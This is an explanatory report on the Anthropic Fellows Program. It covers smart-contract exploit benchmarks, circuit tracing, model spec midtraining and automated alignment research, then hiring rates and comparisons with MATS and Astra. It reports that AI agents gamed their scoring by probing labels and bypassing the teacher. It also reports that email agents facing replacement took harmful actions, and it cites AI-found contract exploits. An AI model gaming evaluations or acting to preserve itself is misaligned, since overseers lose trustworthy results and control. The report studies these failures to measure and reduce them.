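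Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. A developer who checks only an auditing tool's output could therefore overestimate how much the tool will help in a real investigation.

Fellows also contributed to the monitoring benchmark SLEIGHT-Bench, which Anthropic published in May 2026.

### Smart contracts and the $4.6 million figure

The most widely quoted number from the fellows' security work comes from a December 2025 study of smart contracts. These programs often hold money and their code is usually public, so researchers can estimate how much could be stolen through a flaw by running an attack on a private copy of the blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran all their tests this way and took no real funds.

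SCONE-bench is a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent had an hour to find the flaw in a contract and write a working attack. Across ten models, with eight attempts each, agents succeeded on 207 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. However, many of the original attacks were public when the models were trained, so the agents might have reproduced them from training data.

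The $4.6 million comes from a smaller group of 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them. The figure is the simulated value of those 19 attacks, converted at the exchange rates on the days of the original thefts. Two contracts account for 92% of it, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17. From one of the two, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million.

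The total therefore depends mostly on how much money a few contracts held. It is also revenue, not profit, because the researchers selected contracts they knew to be vulnerable, while a real attacker would have to search for them. In its autumn 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that fellows' agents had "identified 4.6M USD in blockchain smart contract vulnerabilities". Human attackers had already exploited all of these vulnerabilities, although the wording could suggest that the agents found new ones.

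A separate search for unknown flaws yielded much less. Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known problems. Both models found two new flaws, and the simulated attacks were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a margin of $218 before labour costs. This narrowly supports the researchers' claim that a profitable automated attack is technically possible.

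Both flaws were real. An independent security researcher rescued the money that the first flaw put at risk and returned it to its owners. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developer of the second contract, and four days after the agent found the flaw, an unrelated attacker used it to take about $1,000.

In its recruitment posts, Anthropic credits this work to "our fellows", but according to the paper, it was a joint project with MATS, the program that hosted both lead authors, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian. Like Petri, the study belongs in both programs' totals.

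Models have since become much better at these attacks. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Xiao also co-authored, reported results on 12 newer contracts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The increase from $4.6 million does not directly measure improvement because the contracts were different. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all attacked the same 12.

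## Circuit tracing, model spec midtraining and automated research

Some fellows have developed methods that other researchers can apply to their own models. An early example is circuit-tracer, a free software library for working out how a language model produces its next word. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built it, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

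*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Two fellows, Hanna and Piotrowski, then wrote an efficient version for models that anyone can download. Anthropic released their version on May 29, 2025, less than three months after the first cohort started. Decode Research, an outside group, added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can use it without writing code.

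### How the software builds an attribution graph

Each layer of a language model contains a set of artificial neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so studying neurons one by one explains little. Researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLP's output using a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features match a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the Spanish language.

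An attribution graph is a map of how these features affected one another, and the model's output, on a single prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how to make one:

1. The user chooses a model, loads a set of transcoders for it and enters a prompt.
2. The software runs the prompt and records the active features. Because transcoders are imperfect imitations, it also adds error nodes, which stand for the difference between the transcoders' output and the real MLPs' output.
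3. It freezes the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and some internal scaling factors. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. It works backwards from each feature, and from the likeliest next tokens, to calculate those contributions.
5. It removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
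6. The user reads the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, labels the feature, and groups similar ones together.

The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of its effect on the target. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a Texas feature. It contributes 3. If the only other source contributes −1, the Texas feature receives a total of 2.

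The fifth step has to account for indirect effects too, because a feature may matter only through others. The software takes the size of every connection, ignoring its sign, and scales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, M² covers all paths of two steps, M³ all paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

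where I is the identity matrix. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and lost about 20% of the explanation.

### Testing a graph: from Dallas to Austin

A graph is only a hypothesis, because a transcoder can reproduce a model's output without working the way the model does. Researchers test the hypothesis by changing a feature's activation and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

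Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its most likely answer was Austin, with a probability of 44%. The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model first identified the state and then its capital. A similar prompt about Oakland produced a group of California features.

The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Sacramento became the most likely answer, at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. In a second test, they suppressed the Spanish features while the model was completing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model switched to English.

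These changes are well outside the features' normal range. They are good evidence that the state features can determine the answer, but weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma also uses shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

### Which models it covers, and who has used it

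The first release supported Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. By November 2025 the fellows had added Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The package page for an outside developer's modified version of *circuit-tracer* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A free online GPU is enough for Gemma 2 2B, but larger models need up to 40 GB of GPU memory.

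By the time of the joint review, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Anyone can make a graph in a browser, so the count measures interest more than discovery. Research that builds on the library is better evidence of discovery. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, from April 2026, uses the library's interface to find and label circuits, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma model that also processes images. The nonprofit EleutherAI independently released its own version of the method at about the same time as the fellows.

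Lindsey and colleagues found that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, but acknowledged that the behaviors of small models, and the mechanisms behind them, were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

There is no single figure for the share of a model's computation that the graphs miss. In one example graph from an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone. The other 39% began at error nodes. That graph used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to all later layers. With simpler per-layer transcoders, they could trace only 37% for the same prompt. The fellows' library offers only per-layer transcoders for Qwen3, and Hanna and colleagues do not give an equivalent figure for any of the models it supports.

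A stricter test runs the model on transcoders alone, with no error nodes to correct them. In this test, the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out the prompts on which the original model's predictions were most confident, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

Neither measure captures the frozen attention patterns. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following that letter but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. When the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, error nodes hid almost all of the refusal's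 origin.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Circuit tracing therefore helps auditors form hypotheses about a model, but gives them little assurance that nothing is wrong.

### Model spec midtraining: teaching the reasons first

Some AI companies write a document, called a model spec or a constitution, that describes how their model should behave. They usually teach the model to follow it by fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. But the same conversations can fit several principles, and the model may learn the wrong one.

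Li and colleagues add a stage called model spec midtraining between pretraining and this fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied AI-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The later fine-tuning conversations then train it to act on the principles covered in those documents.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They put one copy of Llama 3.1 8B through midtraining on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

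The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Since the cheese data were identical, the difference must have come from midtraining. Models given the midtraining but no cheese data showed weaker effects, so the fine-tuning contributed too.

### Fewer harmful actions by Qwen agents

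Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, which fellows had studied in simulated companies. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and about harming others to protect a goal. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were all short conversations with one question and one answer, but in the test the model was again an email agent facing replacement.

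| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of harmful actions | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining followed by fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The improvement is large, and it carried over from simple chat to a long task with tools. However, the spec addressed the same motives that the test provokes, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that a spec's writers did not foresee.

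Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and between 10 and 60 for Qwen3. These figures don't count the midtraining documents, which totaled 41 million tokens. The advantage shrank as Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on answers with written reasoning eventually did as well as the combined method, and both brought misbehavior close to zero. They ran this comparison with only one random seed. They acknowledge that midtraining may add little for developers who already do a lot of reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

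They also used the method to compare three versions of a spec, all with the same five rules. One stated the rules without explanation, another gave the reasons for each, and the third broke them into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions produced better behavior than the bare rules. Giving reasons was most effective at reducing how often a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Companies have mostly made such choices by philosophical argument, so even a small experiment is useful.

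### What happened when others tried midtraining

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than those Li and colleagues used. The team trained it on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits and on conversations that demonstrated those traits. It tested the results in four unfamiliar settings, including agentic misalignment and long conversations with a simulated user who had delusions.

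Fine-tuning on the conversations helped in all four settings. Midtraining helped in most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. The final models showed no significant loss of ability, but the team had spent many weeks without a positive result, and midtraining had often severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

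The researchers suspect that it helped to start from a model that had not yet had chat training, and to use a document that explained how to weigh the traits against one another. They did not test most of these choices separately. Their experience supports the basic idea but suggests that Li and colleagues' results are not easy to reproduce on a commercial model.

A more serious limit is that further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the behavior that midtraining had instilled while leaving the model's abilities intact, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in a study for MATS. Developers routinely train a model further after teaching it how to behave, and ordinary tests of ability would not reveal the loss, so they would have to repeat the safety tests after each later round of training. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that mixing in harmless text written by the model itself partly remedied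 the damage to abilities.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings.

Fellows probably wrote part of the post. According to a note on it, the research was "partially done as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program", but the author line does not identify the fellows. The joint first authors, Jiaxin Wen and Liang Qiu, are the most likely to have been fellows. Anthropic's summary credits the study to the program without the word "partially".

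The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale version of scalable oversight in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and teaches a stronger one. Here the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and the student one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer, without seeing any correct labels during training. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

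PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the best possible score was 80% and the student reached 75%, the PGR would be 15/20, or 0.75.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Two of the authors | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
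| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Reported cost | Not given | About $18,000 |

The agents did far better, but the comparison is uneven. The two people spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the humans would have worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data.

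Results on other data are therefore a better guide. The agents' best method, found on the chat task, reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human result for code. A second method reached 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data used to develop them.

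The agents also cheated in ways the authors had not predicted. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some discovered the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. It concludes that automated research will require scoring that the agents cannot tamper with and people to inspect the agents' results and methods.

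### What this means for a four-month project

The $18,000 would cover less than five weeks of the $3,850 weekly stipend Anthropic has advertised for fellows. For that price, the agents tried variations, tuned them and discarded the failures, which is work that can take up much of a short research project. The figure does not include the time people spent building the datasets, removing shortcuts from them, and looking for cheating.

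The agents made much faster progress when people gave each one a different, loosely worded starting direction than when all nine were free to choose. Without those directions, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving them a detailed workflow made their results worse. Supervising such agents apparently requires some judgment about where to look but little step-by-step management.

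Even that judgment may matter less on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to correct known faults such as deception and flattery. Research guidance from experienced people did not improve their results. These faults already have public benchmarks, so the agents could check their own progress. In parts of the midtraining project, Li and colleagues could likewise measure each version by its rate of harmful actions.

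Other fellows' projects began without a target of this kind. Agents could have run many of the follow-up experiments once Cloud and colleagues had asked whether lists of numbers could pass on a preference for owls, but no existing score would have led an agent to that question. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If that happens, fellows' time would be better spent choosing problems and checking results than tuning methods, and Anthropic's demand for junior staff could also change.

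Results without a clear measure are also the hardest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Asking experts to grade the work would only partly solve this problem, since the experienced researchers in the TASTE study agreed about research proposals hardly more often than chance.

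## How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has recruited from the program since the program's second round of applications, so hires are part of its output, along with papers. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that more than 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full-time. By autumn 2026, it reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined, counting only those who did so to work on AI safety.

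Between those dates, Anthropic's job postings instead reported the share of fellows who received an offer. Some people turn offers down, so a group's offer rate is at least as high as its joining rate.

### The figures and their wording

| Date | Where Anthropic gave it | Wording | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Program announcement | More than 40% of the first cohort joined as full-time employees | Hires |
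| December 2025 to March 2026 | Job postings | "In previous cohorts, over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer" | Offers |
| April to July 2026 | Job postings | "In previous cohorts, 25-50% of fellows received a full-time offer" | Offers |
| Autumn 2026 | Program announcement | Over 35% of fellows "from past cohorts" later "joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety" | Hires into safety work |

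Anthropic gave no hiring figure when it advertised for its second cohort in August 2025, because the first cohort was still at work. Its first figure appeared in a post on X, which Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) dates to December 11, 2025, giving the figure as 40%, not "over 40%". Two days later Anthropic was also advertising the offer rate. It kept that wording until at least March 2026, had switched to the wider range by April 11, and was still using that range in July.

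In all these postings, Anthropic warned that it did not guarantee any fellow an offer. Anthropic also cited the 40% offer rate in its January 2026 posting for security fellows, but that separate fellowship had not yet started, so the rate was weak evidence of security applicants' chances.

### How the figures fit together

The four statements are consistent. Only the first cohort had finished by December 2025, so the first two statements are almost certainly about the same people. If more than 40% of them joined, more than 40% must have had offers.

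The later range may also indicate how many fellows declined offers. If "25-50%" means that the offer rate was 25% in the lowest cohort and 50% in the highest, the first cohort's rate was within that range. In a cohort of 15, seven is the only whole number above 40% and no higher than 50%, so seven fellows would have received offers and all seven would have accepted. On the same reading, at most one person could have declined if the first cohort had 10 to 15 fellows, the number Anthropic had planned for.

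Such a high acceptance rate is believable, since Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there. Location is one likely reason to decline an offer, because fellows can work remotely but Anthropic expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices. Anthropic has not explained the range, and the calculation fails if it was only a loose guide for applicants.

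The range also fits the latest joining rate, but only if some cohorts had much higher joining rates than others. If half of all past fellows were in cohorts with a 25% offer rate, at least 45% of the other half must have joined for the overall rate to reach 35%.

### Whether the rate has fallen

The first cohort was too small for the change from 40% to 35% to establish a decline. It had 15 fellows, so 40% is six people, and one more or one fewer would have moved the rate by almost seven percentage points.

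A 95% confidence interval makes the uncertainty clearer. It treats the 15 fellows as a sample of the people Anthropic might have chosen, and gives the range of underlying hiring rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard version for small groups, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share hired, n is the number of fellows and z is 1.96. For six out of 15 this gives 0.42 ± 0.22, or about 20% to 64%. "Over 40%" strictly requires seven out of 15, which gives about 25% to 70%. Both intervals easily include 35%.

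If every fellow had a 35% chance of being hired, a cohort of 15 would still produce seven or more hires about a quarter of the time.

The December 2025 joining rate also covers any full-time job at Anthropic, while the newer one covers only safety work. A fellow who joined a product team would count only in the first, so the newer share for all roles could still be 40% or more. Recent fellows have also had less time to go through Anthropic's hiring process. The overall joining rate may therefore have fallen, stayed the same, or even risen somewhat.

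### How many people joined

Anthropic gives only percentages, so the number of hires has to be estimated. It is probably below 70, which is 35% of Anthropic's 200 fellows, because the 35% applies to past cohorts and the 200 include people still in the program.

If the first cohort had 15 fellows and the other 185 were spread evenly over the four later start dates Anthropic had announced, each later cohort would have had about 46 fellows.

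| Fellows counted as "past" | Number of fellows | 35% of them |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 200 | 70 |
| All except those who started in late September 2026 | 154 | 54 |
| Only those who started before July 2026 | 108 | 38 |

The last row best fits the phrase "past cohorts" because the July fellows had not yet finished. Baig and colleagues, who used fellows' proposals in their TASTE study, mention an early 2026 cohort that doesn't match any announced start date. If it was a separate cohort of similar size, the estimate rises from 38 to about 44.

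The best guess therefore seems to be around 40 hires. The true number could be lower if the newest cohorts were the largest, or higher because Anthropic wrote "over 35%" and "more than 200". Either way, the number of fellows hired has grown several times since the first cohort's six or seven, regardless of any change in the hiring rate.

Forty people would be a little over 1% of Anthropic's staff of more than 3,500 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Fortune). They matter far more to the safety teams, which are much smaller. In September 2025 Anthropic said that most of the Alignment Science team's recent hires had come through the fellows program and similar programs.

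### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic does not publish a breakdown of its offers or hires by cohort, so outsiders cannot check for a trend. It probably has the data, because its September 2025 advertisement for a program lead listed tracking and reporting the program's metrics as one of the duties.

It also does not report what jobs the fellows took. "Full-time on AI safety" could describe a researcher who chooses projects or an engineer who maintains the software for running them. The difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to leave a senior engineering job for a four-month fellowship.

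There is also no figure for how long fellows stay. The first cohort's six months ended in September 2025, so its members can have been employees for little more than a year. The 35% describes what fellows joined to do, so it would include anyone who left three months later or who may have since moved to other work inside the company. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

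Least is known about the fellows Anthropic did not hire, who are probably the majority. Anthropic wrote in its latest announcement that it had supported "many more fellows" in finding full-time safety work elsewhere. If that means more than it hired, at least 70% of past fellows now work in the field, which would be a very good result. But "many more" may just mean "many others", which could be a much smaller group. Anthropic doesn't give a number or name the organizations.

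### Fellows on capabilities projects

The 35% figure probably includes few or no fellows from the workstreams outside safety and security, because the first cohort with those workstreams was still running when Anthropic published it. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of a job for applicants in reinforcement learning or ML systems. Their chance might be higher, since demand for people who can make Claude more capable might well exceed demand for safety researchers, or lower, since Anthropic might fill those jobs from its ordinary applicants.

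The wording will matter more once these fellows finish. Suppose a future cohort has 40 people, half of them in safety, and Anthropic hires eight from each half. The overall hiring rate is 16 of 40, or 40%. If the eight hired from the safety half take safety jobs and the other eight do not, the rate under Anthropic's current wording is 8 of 40, or 20%. If Anthropic counts only fellows from the safety workstream, the rate is 8 of 20, or 40% again. All three figures would be accurate, but a reader could not tell from the percentage alone whether the program was still supplying safety researchers at its earlier rate.

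### Some fellows who stayed

Later papers list at least two former fellows, Alex Cloud and Runjin Chen, as affiliated with Anthropic. Minh Le and Winnie Xiao have also continued to work with Anthropic's researchers, which suggests they have jobs there but doesn't prove it, since the company also publishes with outsiders.

These people are easy to trace because they led well-known projects and kept publishing with the same colleagues. A fellow who returned to software engineering or joined a team that doesn't publish would have no such publication record. The examples confirm that some fellows who wrote the program's best-known papers moved to Anthropic, but they don't help estimate the hiring rate.

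### Fewer junior technical hires

Later cohorts will be looking for jobs at Anthropic as junior positions make up a shrinking share of its technical hiring, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues), which the company published on October 16, 2026. The study drew on employment records, surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews with staff, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

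The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, postings for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025, and by April 2026 engineering and research teams were emphasizing lower-level hiring less. In a survey that month, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

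These are shares of a workforce that tripled in a year, while the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56%. If Anthropic grew from about 1,170 people to 3,500, and the other percentages apply at those two points, the number of junior technical employees rose from about 150 to about 275. This estimate is rough because the percentages do not all cover the same period. It is also a poor guide to the present, since many of those people may have joined before the sharp drop in postings.

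Wilmers and colleagues connect the change with Claude agents. By August, agents in sessions directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. Some of their evidence supports this connection. 华尔街见闻 reports that the number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Performance engineering, which makes software run faster, was among the most affected, and one interviewee said the team's hiring needs changed almost overnight.

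Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells the agents that it credits with the change, so it has an interest in showing that they can do a lot of work. It was also growing rapidly and had many applicants, so it might have chosen more experienced people even without the agents. The evidence that the junior share fell is stronger than the evidence for why it fell, though the cause may not matter much to a fellow looking for a job.

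### What this could mean for later cohorts

The change could hurt fellows because a mentor with long experience usually proposes the idea, and the fellow, who may be new to research, runs the experiments. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, that the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Senior researchers once needed large teams to carry out their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

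Not all fellows are junior, however. Anthropic first designed the program for mid-career professionals, and an engineer with ten years' experience might be hired well above the lowest level. USC Viterbi recommended the January 2027 cohort to recent graduates, who may find it harder to get hired. The fellowship may give them a publication and a strong reference, but Anthropic now has far fewer of the jobs they would most naturally move into.

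So far, the fall in junior hiring has not had an obvious effect on fellows' chances of being hired. Most fellows from past cohorts finished after December 2025, when postings for juniors began to drop sharply, and the joining rate across all past cohorts was still above 35%. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic changed "over 40%" to "25-50%" in its postings. Its teams were turning away from junior hires at the time, but the October 2025 cohort was also finishing, so the new range may only reflect a second set of results.

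The fellowship may have become more useful to both Anthropic and the fellows. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic now put less weight on technical expertise and more on autonomy and judgment. Those last two qualities are hard to assess in an hour-long coding interview. A mentor who has watched someone handle a vague research question for four months has much better evidence of them, and a fellow without a research record has a chance to show what they can do.

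Even so, the program may be growing faster than the number of suitable jobs. On the figures above, Anthropic added about 1,250 technical employees in a year. If it added as many again and 9% were junior, it would have about 110 junior technical openings, not counting replacements for people who leave. Four cohorts of 40 fellows, at a 35% joining rate, would produce 56 hires, who would fill about half of those openings if they all entered at junior level. To maintain that rate while expanding the program, Anthropic would have to make the fellowship one of its main sources of junior staff or hire many fellows at higher levels. Otherwise the joining rate will fall, even if Anthropic hires as many fellows each year as it does now.

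According to Token Runner, the study lists Anthropic's current measures as stock ownership, an early warning system for threatened jobs and moves to new roles within the company, but says "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". All of these measures help people who already work at Anthropic, which excludes fellows.

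## How mentorship, pay and compute compare with outside programs

Anthropic pays its fellows more than twice as much as MATS does and nearly twice as much as Constellation's Astra Fellowship does. Its compute budget was also much larger than MATS's until MATS recently caught up. All three programs promise similar supervision, usually a weekly meeting with a senior researcher. They differ more in who employs those researchers, which affects the questions a fellow can work on.

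### What Anthropic gives its fellows

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in the United Kingdom or C$4,300 in Canada. Fellows also got benefits, which varied by country, and about $15,000 a month for compute. In its autumn 2026 announcement, Anthropic gave the same compute figure but referred applicants to the job posting for the stipend, so pay may differ for the January 2027 cohort.

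For the first cohort, Anthropic set the stipend at $2,100 a week and put about $10,000 per fellow per month into a shared budget for compute, human data (paying people to write or judge examples) and other research costs. An expensive project could use more than $10,000 a month if others used less. Anthropic has since raised the stipend by 83% and the compute budget by 50%.

Fellows in London seem to earn less than those in Berkeley. Anthropic's new Residency for senior people pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) gives the British range as £265,000 to £375,000. If Anthropic meant the two ranges to be equal, it used a rate of about $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, the London fellows' stipend of £2,310 is worth about $3,070, a fifth less than the American stipend.

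For supervision, Anthropic originally promised fellows project ideas, weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack. In three projects for which it lists names, a pair of fellows had at least two experienced supervisors. Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng mentored Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian on smart contracts, and two Anthropic researchers mentored the two fellows who built circuit-tracer. Alex Cloud and Minh Le had mentors "including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans" for subliminal learning, one of whom came from outside Anthropic.

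That level of attention may be hard to keep up. Anthropic named 14 potential mentors for the first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, or about one per fellow. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it named 15, nine of whom had been on the earlier list. If those cohorts had about 46 fellows each, each had about three fellows per named mentor. The actual ratio is probably lower, because Anthropic presented the second list as incomplete and fellows often share a project.

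At launch, Anthropic said that all projects would use public interfaces and open models, but it has since changed this to "primarily". Under this rule, fellows can test how Claude behaves by paying for access like any customer. To study a model's activations, they usually have to use an open model such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma, as the persona vector and circuit-tracer teams did.

### MATS: more mentors and a research manager

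MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and many smaller organizations. Its first autumn cohort started on September 28, 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The program's seven tracks include theory, policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations, as well as the experimental work that Anthropic's safety fellows do.

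MATS applicants choose among mentors before they have an offer. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they apply first to tracks and then to streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process produces a single offer. Anthropic fellows, by contrast, accept a place in the program before hearing mentors' pitches.

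MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact over Slack, but warns that the amount of support varies. It also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly to track progress, help when a project gets stuck, and help with deadlines and grant applications. Anthropic does not mention an equivalent role in its postings. A research manager could be particularly useful to newcomers, who may find it easier to tell a manager that a project is failing than to tell a possible future employer.

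The winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks and pays $1,600 a week. MATS also pays for travel, housing, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Its compute budget has grown very quickly:

| MATS cohort | Length | Stipend per week | Compute per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | 12 weeks | $1,600 | up to $4,000 |

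MATS advertises some of these amounts by the month, counting four weeks as a month. For example, it lists the winter stipend as both $6,400 a month and $19,200 for 12 weeks. Fellows on non-technical tracks get up to half as much compute as those on technical ones.

After the initial 10 or 12 weeks, MATS offers an extension of six to 12 months, at $7,680 a month with continued compute and mentorship. MATS put the share of fellows who continued at about 75% in its summer 2026 posting and over 80% in its autumn posting. For winter 2027, it gives a success rate of over 80% among fellows who apply for an extension, which excludes those who don't want one.

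### Astra and OpenAI's fellowship

Constellation, which also recruits Anthropic's fellows, runs Astra at its research center in Berkeley. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in the round from September 2026 to February 2027 get $8,400 a month, up to $15,000 a month for compute, and separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. The mentor's organization pitches projects at the start, much as Anthropic does.

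Astra has changed its format in the same direction as Anthropic. The January 2026 round lasted three months, with a possible three-month extension, and the current round is a single five-month term. Constellation covered housing and travel for the first round in 2024 but does not list either among the current benefits.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* names 11 mentors for experimental work, but three of them, from Anthropic and OpenAI, take part through their own companies' fellowships. Of the other eight, five work at Redwood Research, two at Truthful AI and one at SecureBio. Fellows in strategy and governance can choose from more than 30 mentors.

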